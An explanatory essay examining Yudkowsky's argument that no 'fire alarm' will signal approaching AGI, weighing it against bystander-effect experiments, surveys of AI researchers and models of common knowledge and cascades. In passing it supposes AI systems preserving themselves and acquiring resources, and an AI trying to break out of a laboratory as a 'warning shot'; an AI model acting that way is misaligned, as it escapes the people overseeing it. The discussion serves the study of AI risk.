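# The argument that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence

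## What does the argument say?

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He predicted that no event short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself would make it common knowledge that AGI is near and that acting on the danger is socially acceptable. Something is common knowledge in this sense if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He argued that people who wait for such an event before they start preparing will therefore start too late.

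People who work on the subject use "AGI" for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across different domains, according to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021). Such a system could do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Definitions differ, and Yudkowsky's essay doesn't give one, so people can disagree about what would count as a sign of AGI, or even as its arrival.

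Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Some writers set a higher standard. The glossary in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) defines alignment as the challenge of getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known short statement of the difficulty, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom also argue that an AGI would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. If they are right, a system with a slightly wrong goal could conflict seriously with people, so its makers would want to solve the problem before switching it on.

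### The debate in 2017

Most AI researchers in 2017 did not think this work was urgent. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed people who had presented papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. When asked how valuable it was to work on Russell's problem now, compared with other problems in the field, 22% answered "much less valuable" and 41% "less valuable". Only about 8% thought it was more valuable or much more so.

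Those figures do not separate respondents who thought the problem unreal from those who thought it premature. A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), comes closer. In it, 54% of respondents called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, and Yudkowsky was attacking this combination of views.

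Some prominent people, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, rejected the worry outright. Brooks published an article on mistaken AI predictions in the same month as the essay. An extract appeared in Boing Boing as *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), and in it he listed AI with values different from ours, which might try to destroy us, among the "things that are not going to happen". The economist Robin Hanson took the risk more seriously but still favoured waiting. In *Foom justifies AI risk efforts now* (2017), he wrote that the main reason for society to be concerned already was the "foom" scenario, in which an AI system becomes enormously more capable in a very short time, and that he thought this scenario much less likely than Yudkowsky did. Two years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that anyone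 who wants to spend money and effort on the problem now needs a compelling reason, because we will know more about it later and those resources have other uses.

Hanson gave an argument for delay, but Yudkowsky's main target was a vaguer attitude that he met in conversation and in popular articles by heads of AI laboratories. People with this attitude said that AGI was too far off for useful work, without saying what would have to happen to change their minds.

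### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky wrote a discursive essay and did not number his premises, apart from five grounds for rejecting delay. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. When a danger is ambiguous, people in company hold back because they fear looking foolish, and they mistake that fear for doubt about the danger.
2. A real fire alarm removes the fear, although it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door.
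3. Every sign of AGI that appears before AGI itself will stay open to dispute.
4. A disputed sign cannot make it common knowledge that AGI is near and that it is acceptable to act.
5. So no fire alarm for AGI will sound.
6. People who put off work on alignment are in effect waiting for such an alarm.
7. So they will wait until it is too late to help much.

The psychology comes from a 1968 experiment in which students sat in a room that filled with smoke, and Yudkowsky added his own inference about real alarms. If people stay seated because they think a fire is too unlikely to be worth leaving for, they should be even more reluctant to leave when they hear an alarm, because alarms go with actual fires less often than smoke does. (He could not recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a fire.) But in his experience, people leave readily when an alarm rings. He concluded that people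 stay because they worry about what the others in the room believe, not because they think a fire is unlikely, and that an alarm removes that worry.

He applied this to AI with a thought experiment near the end of the essay. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, but feels that this is too uncertain to act on, imagines that everyone else on Earth has the same estimate and that everyone agrees on the right policy at 50%. The date of AGI is just as uncertain as before. If the person now feels quite differently about acting, uncertainty about the date had little to do with their original hesitation.

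In most of the essay, Yudkowsky argues that the signs of approaching AGI will remain open to dispute. He says that Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi thought their own breakthroughs were remote or impossible a few years before they achieved them. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, but nearly everyone who offers an opinion has only average knowledge. Researchers also judge how far away AGI is by how hard the work feels with current tools, and those tools improve. Yudkowsky doubts that confident statements about AGI being decades away come from any model of progress. When he asked a panel of well-known researchers at a conference to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years, they were silent at first, then gave two tentative answers.

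Even a striking success does not settle how close artificial general intelligence is, because people are unsure how much thought a given task requires. The first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, as happened with chess. After each success, a sceptic can therefore say that the task turned out to be easy, and will often be right. Yudkowsky read AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading players of the board game Go, as a sign that AI methods were becoming more general, but he granted that anyone could publicly argue the opposite.

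He then turned to the tests that, in his reading, leading scientists had already described in print. They would believe that AGI was imminent when they personally saw how to build it with current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI system seemed intelligent to them in ways that still felt magical. He argued that none of these tests gives useful warning. Only people inside the leading project would see how to build AGI, work at the frontier always feels difficult to the people doing it, and a system intelligent enough to pass the last test would more or less be an AGI.

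Yudkowsky gave much less argument for the step from disputed signs to no alarm than for the claim that the signs will be disputed. He argued in a single sentence that because the smoke "is always going to be arguable", no alarm will produce common knowledge that action is due and acceptable. But in his own account of real alarms, a weak signal makes it acceptable to leave, so acceptability does not depend on strong evidence. His conclusion therefore also requires that nothing else, such as a rule, an authority or a habit, will make it acceptable to act on AGI while the evidence is still in dispute. He gave some reasons to expect this. Eminent researchers would go on writing articles against alarm, and people in the field had bad memories of the hype that preceded earlier collapses in AI funding.

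Yudkowsky argued against waiting with an analogy borrowed from Russell. If astronomers saw a spaceship and knew that it would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Someone who really planned to begin later would have a schedule of tasks and starting dates, and Yudkowsky saw no such schedules. In MIRI's early days, he had noticed that people who gave one year tended to give again the next, while people who planned to give "next year" were quite often still planning to a year later. He expected institutions to behave in much the same way, and thought that one that ignores a plain danger is unlikely to become competent when it receives a vaguer warning.

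Yudkowsky argues that waiting would be a mistake even if there were an alarm. Once everyone knew that AGI was close and agreed on what to do, alignment would no longer be neglected, and a latecomer could add little. MIRI's newsletter quoted his summary of the alternatives: "Not act until it's too late to help much, in the best case". The spaceship analogy therefore gives a reason to start now that doesn't depend on the claim about alarms. That claim removes the excuse that a clear signal will come in time.

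### Three claims that readers run together

"There is no fire alarm for AGI" can mean that there will be no evidence, no evidence that people agree on, or no social permission to act. Different observations would refute each claim.

Yudkowsky denied claiming that there would be no evidence that AGI is coming. There may well be such evidence, which he compared to smoke under a door. Any development that should change a reasonable person's estimate of when AGI will arrive counts, and by his own account AlphaGo did, since it changed his views significantly. He came closest to the claim he denied when he gave a substantial probability to a future in which outsiders see little until the end, much as most of the world learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. That was one of several scenarios, and the argument does not depend on it, so steady, visible progress in AI is not an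 objection to the essay.

Yudkowsky claimed that there would be no agreed evidence. A sign that appeared years before AGI would refute him if it persuaded both doubters and believers, and each group could see that the other was persuaded. How many people it would have to persuade is less clear. Yudkowsky wrote of a sign "that everyone knows and agrees on", but no event in history would meet that standard if it were taken literally. Peter McCluskey, in *AI fire alarm scenarios* (2021), set the threshold at roughly 90% of AI researchers. Any such figure is arbitrary, but it makes the claim testable by survey.

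The essay's central claim is about social permission. It would be false if, before AGI arrived, ordinary researchers, executives or officials could take burdensome precautions because they thought it was near, without expecting to lose standing. This would be so even if their forecasts still differed. Being able to act on this belief without embarrassment is stronger evidence than being able to voice it, because it may become normal to talk about AGI arriving soon while it still seems odd to give anything up because of it.

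Yudkowsky treated agreement that AGI is near and social permission to act on that belief as going together, but an event could produce one without the other. Most members of a profession might privately conclude that AGI is near while each assumes that the others think it nonsense, a condition psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Or a law or the example of respected people might make precautions ordinary while experts still disagree about dates.

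He added two conditions that make the claim harder to refute. The alarm must leave time to act (he spoke of signs ten, five or two years ahead), and it must be related to the real state of the technology. He expected any general panic to be uncorrelated with how close AGI was, and perhaps set off by a Hollywood film. Before AGI arrives, nobody can check whether a given panic was well timed. Nothing that happens before then can confirm the prediction either, since an alarm might still sound later.

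Yudkowsky was entirely confident in places: "there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period." Later in the essay he predicted "no fire alarm that is not an actual running AGI". Elsewhere he was more careful. He thought that people would "probably" remain about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very near the end. He allowed that the signs might become so blatant shortly beforehand that it would be acceptable to say AGI was ten years off, though he expected respected people to dispute even that. He said that some social changes had already shifted opinion, including Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Russell's public support, and granted that more such events, or further technical advances, might leave people less uncertain than AlphaGo had. "It could happen!" he wrote, adding that he could not see exactly how. These concessions are hard to square with "Period", so the essay makes better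 sense as a very confident forecast than as a proof of impossibility. A forecast is enough to support the case against waiting, because relying on an alarm is a poor plan if the alarm is very unlikely.

### Fire alarms and warning shots

In this argument, a fire alarm is a signal before AGI that makes it common knowledge that AGI is near and that acting on it is acceptable. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident that shows a danger. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, on AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, gives an example of each. An AI system that tried to break out of a laboratory would be a warning shot. An AI system that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a fire alarm if people widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after. Without that agreement, the medal would add to the evidence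 that AGI is near but would not make it common knowledge.

Writers define "warning shot" and "fire alarm" in different ways. Some reserve "warning shot" for events with disastrous consequences such as mass death, as AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* notes, while others include an AI's escape attempt that someone catches before it does harm. The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, limits the term to global catastrophes. It also defines a fire alarm differently from Yudkowsky, as a sign that creates common knowledge that a technology poses an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. An accident with today's systems could convince everyone that AI is dangerous but leave them as divided as before about how near AGI is, so a warning shot may or may not work as a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's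 sense.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, wrote the longest critique of the essay. She had also run the 2017 survey of researchers with several colleagues. In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), she tentatively accepted that fear of looking scared makes people less cautious. But she denied that real fire alarms work mainly by creating common knowledge, or that people usually need a moment of common knowledge before they respond to a danger. She argued that concern grows gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people speak up early despite the embarrassment, so the absence of an alarm matters much less than Yudkowsky supposed.

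## Do people in groups ignore signs of danger?

Bibb Latané of Columbia University and John Darley of New York University ran the smoke experiment that Yudkowsky relied on. They found that people in a group can ignore signs of danger that most of them would act on alone. The effect was startlingly large, but its cause is less certain, and Yudkowsky favoured a different explanation from the experimenters.

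### The smoke-filled room

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested whether students filling in a questionnaire would leave the room to report artificial white smoke coming in through a vent. Some students sat alone, some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, and the rest sat in groups of three students, none of whom knew the smoke was staged.

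Seventy-five percent of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat beside the two passive actors. Somebody reported the smoke in three of the eight groups of three students, or 38%. In the other five groups, all three students stayed where they were, even when the smoke was, by Yudkowsky's account, thick enough to make them cough.

Comparing the groups' reporting rate directly with the lone students' rate understates the difference, because any of a group's three members could report. If each member behaved as a lone student does, with a 25% chance of staying put, all three would stay put in 0.25³, or about 1.6%, of groups, and someone would report in about 98%. Someone reported in only three of the eight groups. Latané and Darley made this comparison and found that the gap was statistically significant (p < .01). Eight groups make a small sample,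 and an exact 95% confidence interval around the observed rate runs from about 9% to 76%, but even the top of that range is well below 98%.

It is harder to say how much each person's willingness to report fell. Only 3 of the 24 people in these groups (12.5%) reported the smoke, but this is a lower bound, because once one student had gone for help the other two had no need to. If all six of those companions would have gone a moment later, the true figure would be 9 in 24, or 38%, which is still only half the rate for students alone. If group members acted independently, an individual rate of about 15% would produce a report in three groups out of eight. That is not far from the 10% who reported the smoke in front of the actors. Being with two other unsure students therefore seems to have discouraged people from reporting nearly as much as being with two actors told to look calm.

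Stronger evidence did not lead many more people to report the smoke either. One of the 24 reported it in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant, and only two more reported it after that.

### Misreading or embarrassment

Students who had not reported the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it was not a fire. Latané and Darley concluded that the inaction of others had changed how people interpreted what they saw. On this account, someone who notices something odd looks at the others before reacting. If they seem calm despite seeing the same smoke, that person concludes that it is probably harmless. The others see that person looking calm too and reach the same conclusion.

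Yudkowsky thought people in groups ignore signs of danger because they fear looking panicky. Each person tries to appear calm while discreetly watching the others, who are doing the same.

If Latané and Darley are right, the students who stayed had misread the evidence, and would have moved if something had corrected the mistake, such as a neighbour admitting that he was worried too. If Yudkowsky is right, they were too embarrassed to act, and might have stayed even if they had learned much more about the smoke. For AI, the first explanation implies that researchers who call AGI remote believe what they say, partly because their colleagues look unworried, and that better evidence or a frank poll of the field could change their minds. If the second is correct, evidence could keep accumulating with little effect until something made it respectable to act. The essay's inference that people will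 generally fail to act when the signs are disputed is much easier to defend if embarrassment is the main cause.

The three percentages fit both explanations, because two calm companions are misleading evidence as well as an audience. The explanations also depend on each other to some extent. If most of these students would have gone for help when alone, the obvious explanation for their calm together is that people hide their worry in company. That brings embarrassment, or something close to it, back into the misreading account. Grace combines the two in what she calls the "fear shame" hypothesis. Each person is a little less cautious when others are watching, the others take this as a sign of safety, and they become less cautious in turn. A student who said he had decided there was no fire could then have been reporting his belief accurately without knowing what had led him to it.

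### The seizure experiment

In another experiment, published earlier the same year, participants could not see how anyone else was reacting. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, began with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 people had reportedly witnessed without helping, though later researchers have questioned that account. They put each student alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss the personal problems of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, said that he was going to die, choked and fell silent. Only one microphone was live at a time, so the student believed that the others could hear the seizure but could not find out how they were responding.

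Darley and Latané varied how many other listeners each student believed there were, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the fit. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one person would have gone for help if every listener had been a real student. It uses their formula, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the share of students who reported before the fit ended and n is the number of listeners.

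| Other listeners the student believed in | Students | Reported before the fit ended | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener reports before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The share of students who reported in time fell from 85% among those who thought they were the only listener to 31% among those who thought there were four others. The students could not see one another, so they could not have taken anyone's calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. Darley and Latané explained the fall by diffusion of responsibility. A lone listener knows that any help must come from her, while someone who thinks four others are listening can share the duty and the blame with them, or suppose that one of them has already gone for help.

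On the whole, these students recognized the emergency. Many were audibly alarmed ("My God, he's having a fit"), and those who never left their rooms often had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought the students who stayed were still torn between two unpleasant choices and had not decided against helping. However, 20 of the 65 students who filled in a checklist afterwards said it had crossed their minds that the fit was fake.

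Darley and Latané said that students in this experiment still worried about making fools of themselves by overreacting, about spoiling the experiment and about breaking the promised anonymity. Students who believed that they were the only listener had the same worries, but every one of them eventually reported the fit. Darley and Latané thought that students who knew of other listeners had less to lose by doing nothing, so the worries were more likely to stop them from reporting it.

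EBSCO's reference article *Bystander intervention and social psychology* gives the usual names for three distinct mechanisms: audience inhibition, social influence and diffusion of responsibility. Yudkowsky stressed audience inhibition, the fear of how one will look. In the smoke study, Latané and Darley stressed social influence, which is taking one's cue from other people's behaviour. Diffusion of responsibility probably mattered less there than in the seizure study, because the students were breathing the smoke themselves.

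The last column of the table supports that guess. By the end of the fit, the number of listeners had made up almost exactly for each one's reluctance, so the victim was about equally likely to get help in all three conditions, though he waited longer for it when there were more listeners. After 45 seconds, a single listener would have gone for help about half the time, but nobody who believed there were four other listeners had yet moved. In the smoke study, three people together did worse than one person alone (38% against 75%). Seeing one another apparently lowered the chance that anyone would act, which merely knowing about one another had not done by the end of the fit. The comparison is rough because the emergencies were different and the numbers small, but it suggests that diffusion of responsibility cannot explain most of the groups' inaction in the smoke study.

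This evidence doesn't settle whether the students in the smoke were misled by their companions' calm or afraid of embarrassment, and their own explanations are weak evidence. In the seizure study, students in the larger groups said that knowing about the other listeners had made no difference to what they did, but the results showed otherwise. The students in the smoke may also have been wrong about why they stayed. A better test would give some of them, from the start, a silent button for reporting smoke without their companions noticing. Students who suspected a fire but feared embarrassment would press it, and students who had concluded from their companions' calm that there was no fire would not.

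### Was the group wrong?

The students who stayed told themselves that the smoke wasn't really smoke, and Grace points out that they were right. The experiment shows that people behave differently in groups than alone, but not which behavior is mistaken. People may be too easily alarmed when alone, and the presence of others may calm them.

Other people's calm is some evidence that there is no danger. If two people judge the smoke independently, each with a 75% chance of reporting it, both will stay silent only one time in sixteen, so a third person who sees them sitting quietly would have good reason to feel reassured. But in the groups nearly everyone sat quietly, because they were all waiting for one another to react. The silence of any two people therefore carried very little information, and the third person was mistaken to treat it as two independent opinions.

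Reporting the smoke took a minute, while ignoring a fire could be fatal, so a student had reason to check even if a fire seemed unlikely. The groups seem to have made the worse choice given what they knew at the time.

It is harder to say this about AI, because precautions require far more than a minute's effort, and someone who declines to take them may have weighed the case and found it unconvincing. The experiments do give a reason to put less weight on an unworried majority of researchers, since some of them may be unworried about AGI mainly because the others are, but this is no reason to think the majority is wrong.

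### The later record

The 1968 studies started a large literature on the bystander effect, the finding that a person is less likely to respond to an emergency when others are present. The blog post *Bystander Apathy* makes the stronger claim that larger groups are less likely to act "not just individually, but collectively". The smoke study fits this claim, but the seizure study does not, and most later evidence is against it.

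In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts, from animated arguments to serious violence, in the city centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 90.9% of the conflicts, at least one bystander intervened, for example by making a pacifying gesture, holding back an aggressor or consoling a victim. Most bystanders did not intervene (on average, fewer than four out of about 16 did), but each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would by about 10%.

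Philpot and colleagues noted that they had not tested the bystander effect itself, because they did not compare people in groups with people alone. They also defined intervening broadly, and their footage came from nightlife districts, where some of the bystanders had probably been drinking. Earlier researchers found much lower figures for violent incidents, from 11% to 74%, but they relied on police files and on observers in bars, who may have missed a good deal. Even so, Philpot's study is strong evidence against the idea that crowds usually stand by. It agrees with the psychologist Daniel Stalder's 2008 reanalysis of older experiments, which found that victims were more likely to get help from larger groups when the bystanders were separated but knew of one another.

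Someone who sees a street fight can tell what is happening without asking others, which is not always true of someone who sees smoke. Yudkowsky's argument is about ambiguous signs, so the footage has little bearing on it.

In 2011 the psychologist Peter Fischer and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, of the bystander effect in dangerous and non-dangerous emergencies. According to Philpot and colleagues, Fischer's team found that the effect was weaker when people perceived the situation as dangerous. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because people disagree about whether the situation is dangerous.

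The typical size of the effect matters more for Yudkowsky's use of the smoke study. Philpot and colleagues planned their own study to detect a small-to-medium effect in line with that meta-analysis, which they put at an odds ratio of about 1.75. Three in four lone students reported the smoke, which is odds of 3 to 1. Dividing those odds by 1.75 gives a reporting rate of about 63%, and at that rate 95% of groups of three would still include someone who reported the smoke. The fall that Latané and Darley found, from 75% to something like 15%, corresponds to an odds ratio of nearly 18, so Yudkowsky illustrated his argument with an unusually extreme result. Ambiguous smoke and visible companions may well produce extreme results, but a reader who takes the study as typical of groups will expect far more inaction than the literature as a whole supports.

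It would help to know whether the smoke study's results can be replicated. Grace describes a filmed rerun of part of it, in which a lone person jumps up to investigate while people surrounded by actors stay in the room. The film is vivid, but a few trials don't provide rates to compare with the originals, and it leaves out the groups of three without actors. Those groups matter most because they, like groups of AI researchers, contain nobody planted to ignore the danger. The 38% figure still comes from eight groups of students in the 1960s.

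Personal stake also matters. Chekroun and Brauer (2002) staged two kinds of misbehaviour in front of bystanders: graffiti in a shopping-centre elevator and littering in a small neighbourhood park. People considered both equally unacceptable but felt more personally concerned by the littering. The presence of others made them less likely to object to the graffiti, but not to the littering. Telling off a stranger is quite different from responding to a danger, but the result suggests that people may hold back more over AI if they see it as the business of a distant industry than if they think it affects their own lives.

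### From minutes in a room to years of debate

In these experiments, one person could do what was needed by telling the experimenter about the smoke or the seizure. Even if each of twenty people had only the 15% chance of speaking up implied by the smoke groups, and they decided independently, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of them would. Several people had already given warnings about AI by 2017, including Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky. But if AGI is dangerous, one person's report won't deal with it. Many researchers, executives and officials would have to make sacrifices, so each individual's reluctance matters more than it does in a street fight, where two or three willing people are enough.

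The public debate about AI also differs from a room where everyone stays silent. Time magazine quoted Darley and Latané as writing that "until someone acts, no one acts", which suggests that one person acting may prompt others to act. By 2017 several people had warned about AI, but most AI researchers were unmoved, and some experts, like Brooks, were publicly saying that there was no danger. The actors in Latané and Darley's smoke study only ignored the smoke, and nobody in that study or the seizure study had to weigh one respected person's warning against another's reassurance, which is much closer to the position of someone following the argument about AI.

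People who follow AI also have years to read, argue and find out what others think, while the students had minutes. Surveys are similar to the silent button, because a respondent's colleagues do not see the answer. If large numbers of researchers had been secretly alarmed in 2017, that year's survey should have revealed it, but very few respondents rated work on Russell's problem above other work. This is evidence against the idea that many researchers were hiding their fears. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's version, in which people mistake their embarrassment for honest doubt and would give the same answer in private. His version is harder to refute but also harder to support, because sincere doubt and disguised embarrassment would look alike in a survey.

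Grace describes a gradual process in which social pressure leads to "a slower ratcheting of concern and action" but stops neither. The seizure study resembles her account, because help usually came, though late, while the five groups that stayed silent in the smoke are closer to Yudkowsky's. Neither experiment ran long enough to show what such groups would do over years. Public debate gives people many more chances to change their minds, which supports Grace's view, but if AGI is close, a delay of several years could do as much harm as never acting.

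## What does an alarm supply that evidence does not?

Evidence changes what a person believes about a danger. On Yudkowsky's account, an alarm also convinces her that other people have noticed the danger and won't think she is foolish for reacting. Psychologists and game theorists have studied such beliefs about other people for decades. Their work helps explain how a weak sign of fire could get everyone to leave a building, and how a group might start to act without an alarm.

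### Pluralistic ignorance

Student drinking is a standard example of pluralistic ignorance. In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published four studies of attitudes to alcohol on campus. Students believed they were more uncomfortable with campus drinking than the average student, which can't be true of students in general. They made the same mistake about their own friends. Over a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed was the norm, while the women's did not. Students who wrongly thought they were out of step also tended to feel alienated from campus life.

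People make this mistake because they explain their own behaviour differently from the same behaviour in others. A Princeton University introduction to the idea describes a new student who acts as though he fits in to avoid standing out, but takes the same behaviour in other students as proof that they really do fit in.

The economist Timur Kuran studied a related habit, misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure, which he called preference falsification. When many people do it, nobody can see what the others want, and pluralistic ignorance often follows. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) note in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that scholars have used both ideas to explain why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union came as such a surprise. A researcher who privately fears AGI and says the opposite at work is falsifying a preference. Yudkowsky mostly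 had in mind people who have talked themselves out of the fear and so aren't hiding it.

Telling people what others think is a simple remedy for pluralistic ignorance. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) had some new students discuss the common misperception of their peers' views on drinking, while others discussed how individuals make decisions about alcohol. Several months later, the students who had discussed the misperception reported drinking less than the others. If AI researchers were making a similar mistake about one another, a published survey of their views might achieve much of what an alarm would.

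In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) tested how well researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, knew their colleagues' opinions. In May and June 2022 they asked 327 recently published researchers whether they agreed with a list of contested statements, and what share of their colleagues would agree. Some of the predictions were badly wrong. On average, respondents expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They also underestimated by 19 percentage points the share who thought most NLP research was of dubious scientific value.

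The respondents predicted their colleagues' views on AGI fairly accurately. Fifty-eight percent agreed that understanding the development, benefits and risks of AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and they had predicted a similar split. So these researchers do not seem to have been hiding a majority concern from one another in 2022. Michael and colleagues pointed out that NLP researchers already knew AGI was controversial, and that publishing the result let them know that their colleagues knew it too. This made their disagreement close to common knowledge.

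The sample was about 5% of the eligible researchers, mostly academics and mostly in the United States, and the survey did not define "AGI". A bigger limitation is that respondents could think AGI should be a priority without thinking it is near. The survey also didn't ask whether they would think less of a colleague who gave up a promising project out of concern about AGI. A researcher could correctly predict that 58% shared her concern and still expect to look foolish if she acted on it.

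An informal exercise, *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, invited readers to guess what 44 people working on long-term AI issues had said about the danger. The respondents had already chosen to work on the subject, so their answers are a poor guide to what ordinary researchers keep to themselves.

### Common knowledge

Even people who know what the others privately think may fail to act together. The philosopher David Lewis gave an early and influential analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). The political scientist Michael Chwe illustrates the idea in *Rational Ritual* (2001) with two colleagues at opposite ends of a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them to join her for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other comes too. If both hear the shout but can't see each other, neither knows that the other heard it, and both may stay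 on the bus. If they catch each other's eye as she shouts, they can both get off.

A real fire alarm is so loud that anyone who hears it can assume that everyone else hears it too, and that they assume the same about her. But someone who notices smoke may not know whether others have noticed it, and if she points it out, they may just think she has mistaken steam for smoke.

Grace accepts that difference but asks what becomes common knowledge when an alarm rings. People can hardly all know that there is a fire, because there usually isn't one. If they know only that the alarm is ringing, each person still has to judge how seriously to take it, and can still look timid. For a small risk, such as 1%, to be common knowledge, people would have to agree on how often alarms mean fire, and hardly anyone knows that. She suggests they may just know that the risk is high enough to leave, but then it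 is unclear how everyone came to agree on that.

She adds that common knowledge is hard to produce if the signal sometimes fails. Once people know that some listeners find it silly to leave, nobody can be certain that everyone in the building thinks leaving is acceptable. This is a good objection to common knowledge in the strict sense, where everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. But to leave a building, people only need to think it likely enough that the others will approve.

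### A simple model of the decision

A toy formula helps to separate evidence from approval. Suppose a person acts when

pB − C − S(1 − q) > 0

where p is the probability that the danger is real, B is the benefit of acting if it is, C is the cost of acting, S is the penalty for looking foolish, and q is the share of other people she expects to approve. The values in the table are illustrative and come from no experiment. They set B at 20, C at 1 and S at 8.

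| Situation | p | q | Expected benefit, pB | Cost, C | Embarrassment, S(1 − q) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, with nobody watching | 0.3 | – | 6 | 1 | 0 | +5 |
| Smoke, in calm company | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6 | 1 | 6.4 | −1.4 |
| Alarm, in company | 0.1 | 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.6 |

The person stays seated when she sees smoke but leaves when the alarm sounds, even though the alarm is much weaker evidence of fire. Yudkowsky described this pattern, and it doesn't require her to be irrational. The alarm reduces the expected embarrassment of leaving from 6.4 to 0.4, which more than makes up for the weaker evidence.

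With these values, approval can change her decision only if p is between 0.05 and 0.45. Below that range, no amount of approval would justify acting, because the expected benefit would be less than what she would lose by acting. Above it, she would act even if everybody laughed at her. Enough evidence can therefore have the same effect as an alarm. In the calm company of the second row, raising p from 0.3 to just over 0.37 would make her leave the room. The conclusion that evidence about AGI will never be enough depends on assuming, as Yudkowsky did, that it will stay too disputed to raise most people's estimates that high.

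Approval can also rise gradually. The person in the smoke needs to expect a little over 37.5% of the others to approve, and the person who hears the alarm needs to expect 87.5%. Neither needs to be certain, and each could come to expect enough approval through a few private conversations.

Yudkowsky also makes a claim about motives, that the person in the smoke would mistake the −1.4 for a low p. The formula can't represent this claim, so its support has to come from the psychology.

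### How one person can start or stop a cascade

The formula holds q fixed, but in a real group each person who acts changes what the next one expects. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before she will. At that point she begins to gain more than she loses by acting. His main example was a riot, but he thought the same reasoning applied to strikes, to leaving a boring lecture and to bystanders deciding whether to help.

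In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join.

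More generally, let r(t) be the share of the group acting at time t, and let F(x) be the share whose thresholds are x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r(t)) = r(t).

The two crowds are almost identical, so it is risky, as Granovetter warned, to infer what people want from what their group does. A profession in which nobody takes burdensome precautions against AGI may contain many people who would take them if a few colleagues went first. Equally, many people who were barely worried could join a sudden show of concern. Macy and Evtushenko describe an extreme case in which every member of a group will act as soon as one other person does, but nobody goes first, although they are all far more willing to act than the average person in Granovetter's square.

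In Granovetter's model, however, people follow their thresholds exactly. In the second crowd, the people who want to see two others acting will wait forever if they see only one. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this rule with a probability of joining that rises smoothly as the number of people acting approaches the threshold. At the lower of two noise levels they used, someone who wants to see two people acting and sees one joins with probability 1/(1 + e^0.2), or about 45%, at each step, so one missing person rarely stops the whole crowd. They found that this small amount of randomness made outcomes more predictable and could start a cascade in a group with too few instigators, especially a large group.

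A whole profession's attitude to AGI is therefore unlikely to depend on one researcher's courage. Individuals may matter more in a small laboratory, or wherever people see only a few of their colleagues. But these results are about hypothetical crowds. Granovetter's article contained no empirical test, and nobody knows how thresholds are distributed among AI researchers.

An alarm would raise everyone's expectation of approval at the same time. That expectation can also spread one person at a time through a cascade, which requires only visible examples, not common knowledge.

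### What the "everyone agreed" test can show

In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, a person who hesitates to carry out a policy P imagines that everyone shares her 50% estimate for AGI and agrees on P. In the formula, p stays the same and q rises to 1. If she no longer hesitates, Yudkowsky says, her hesitation was not really about when AGI will arrive.

That inference is mostly sound. One exception is a person who distrusts her own estimate. If billions of people had independently estimated 50%, their agreement would be good evidence for that figure, and she could reasonably be more confident in it.

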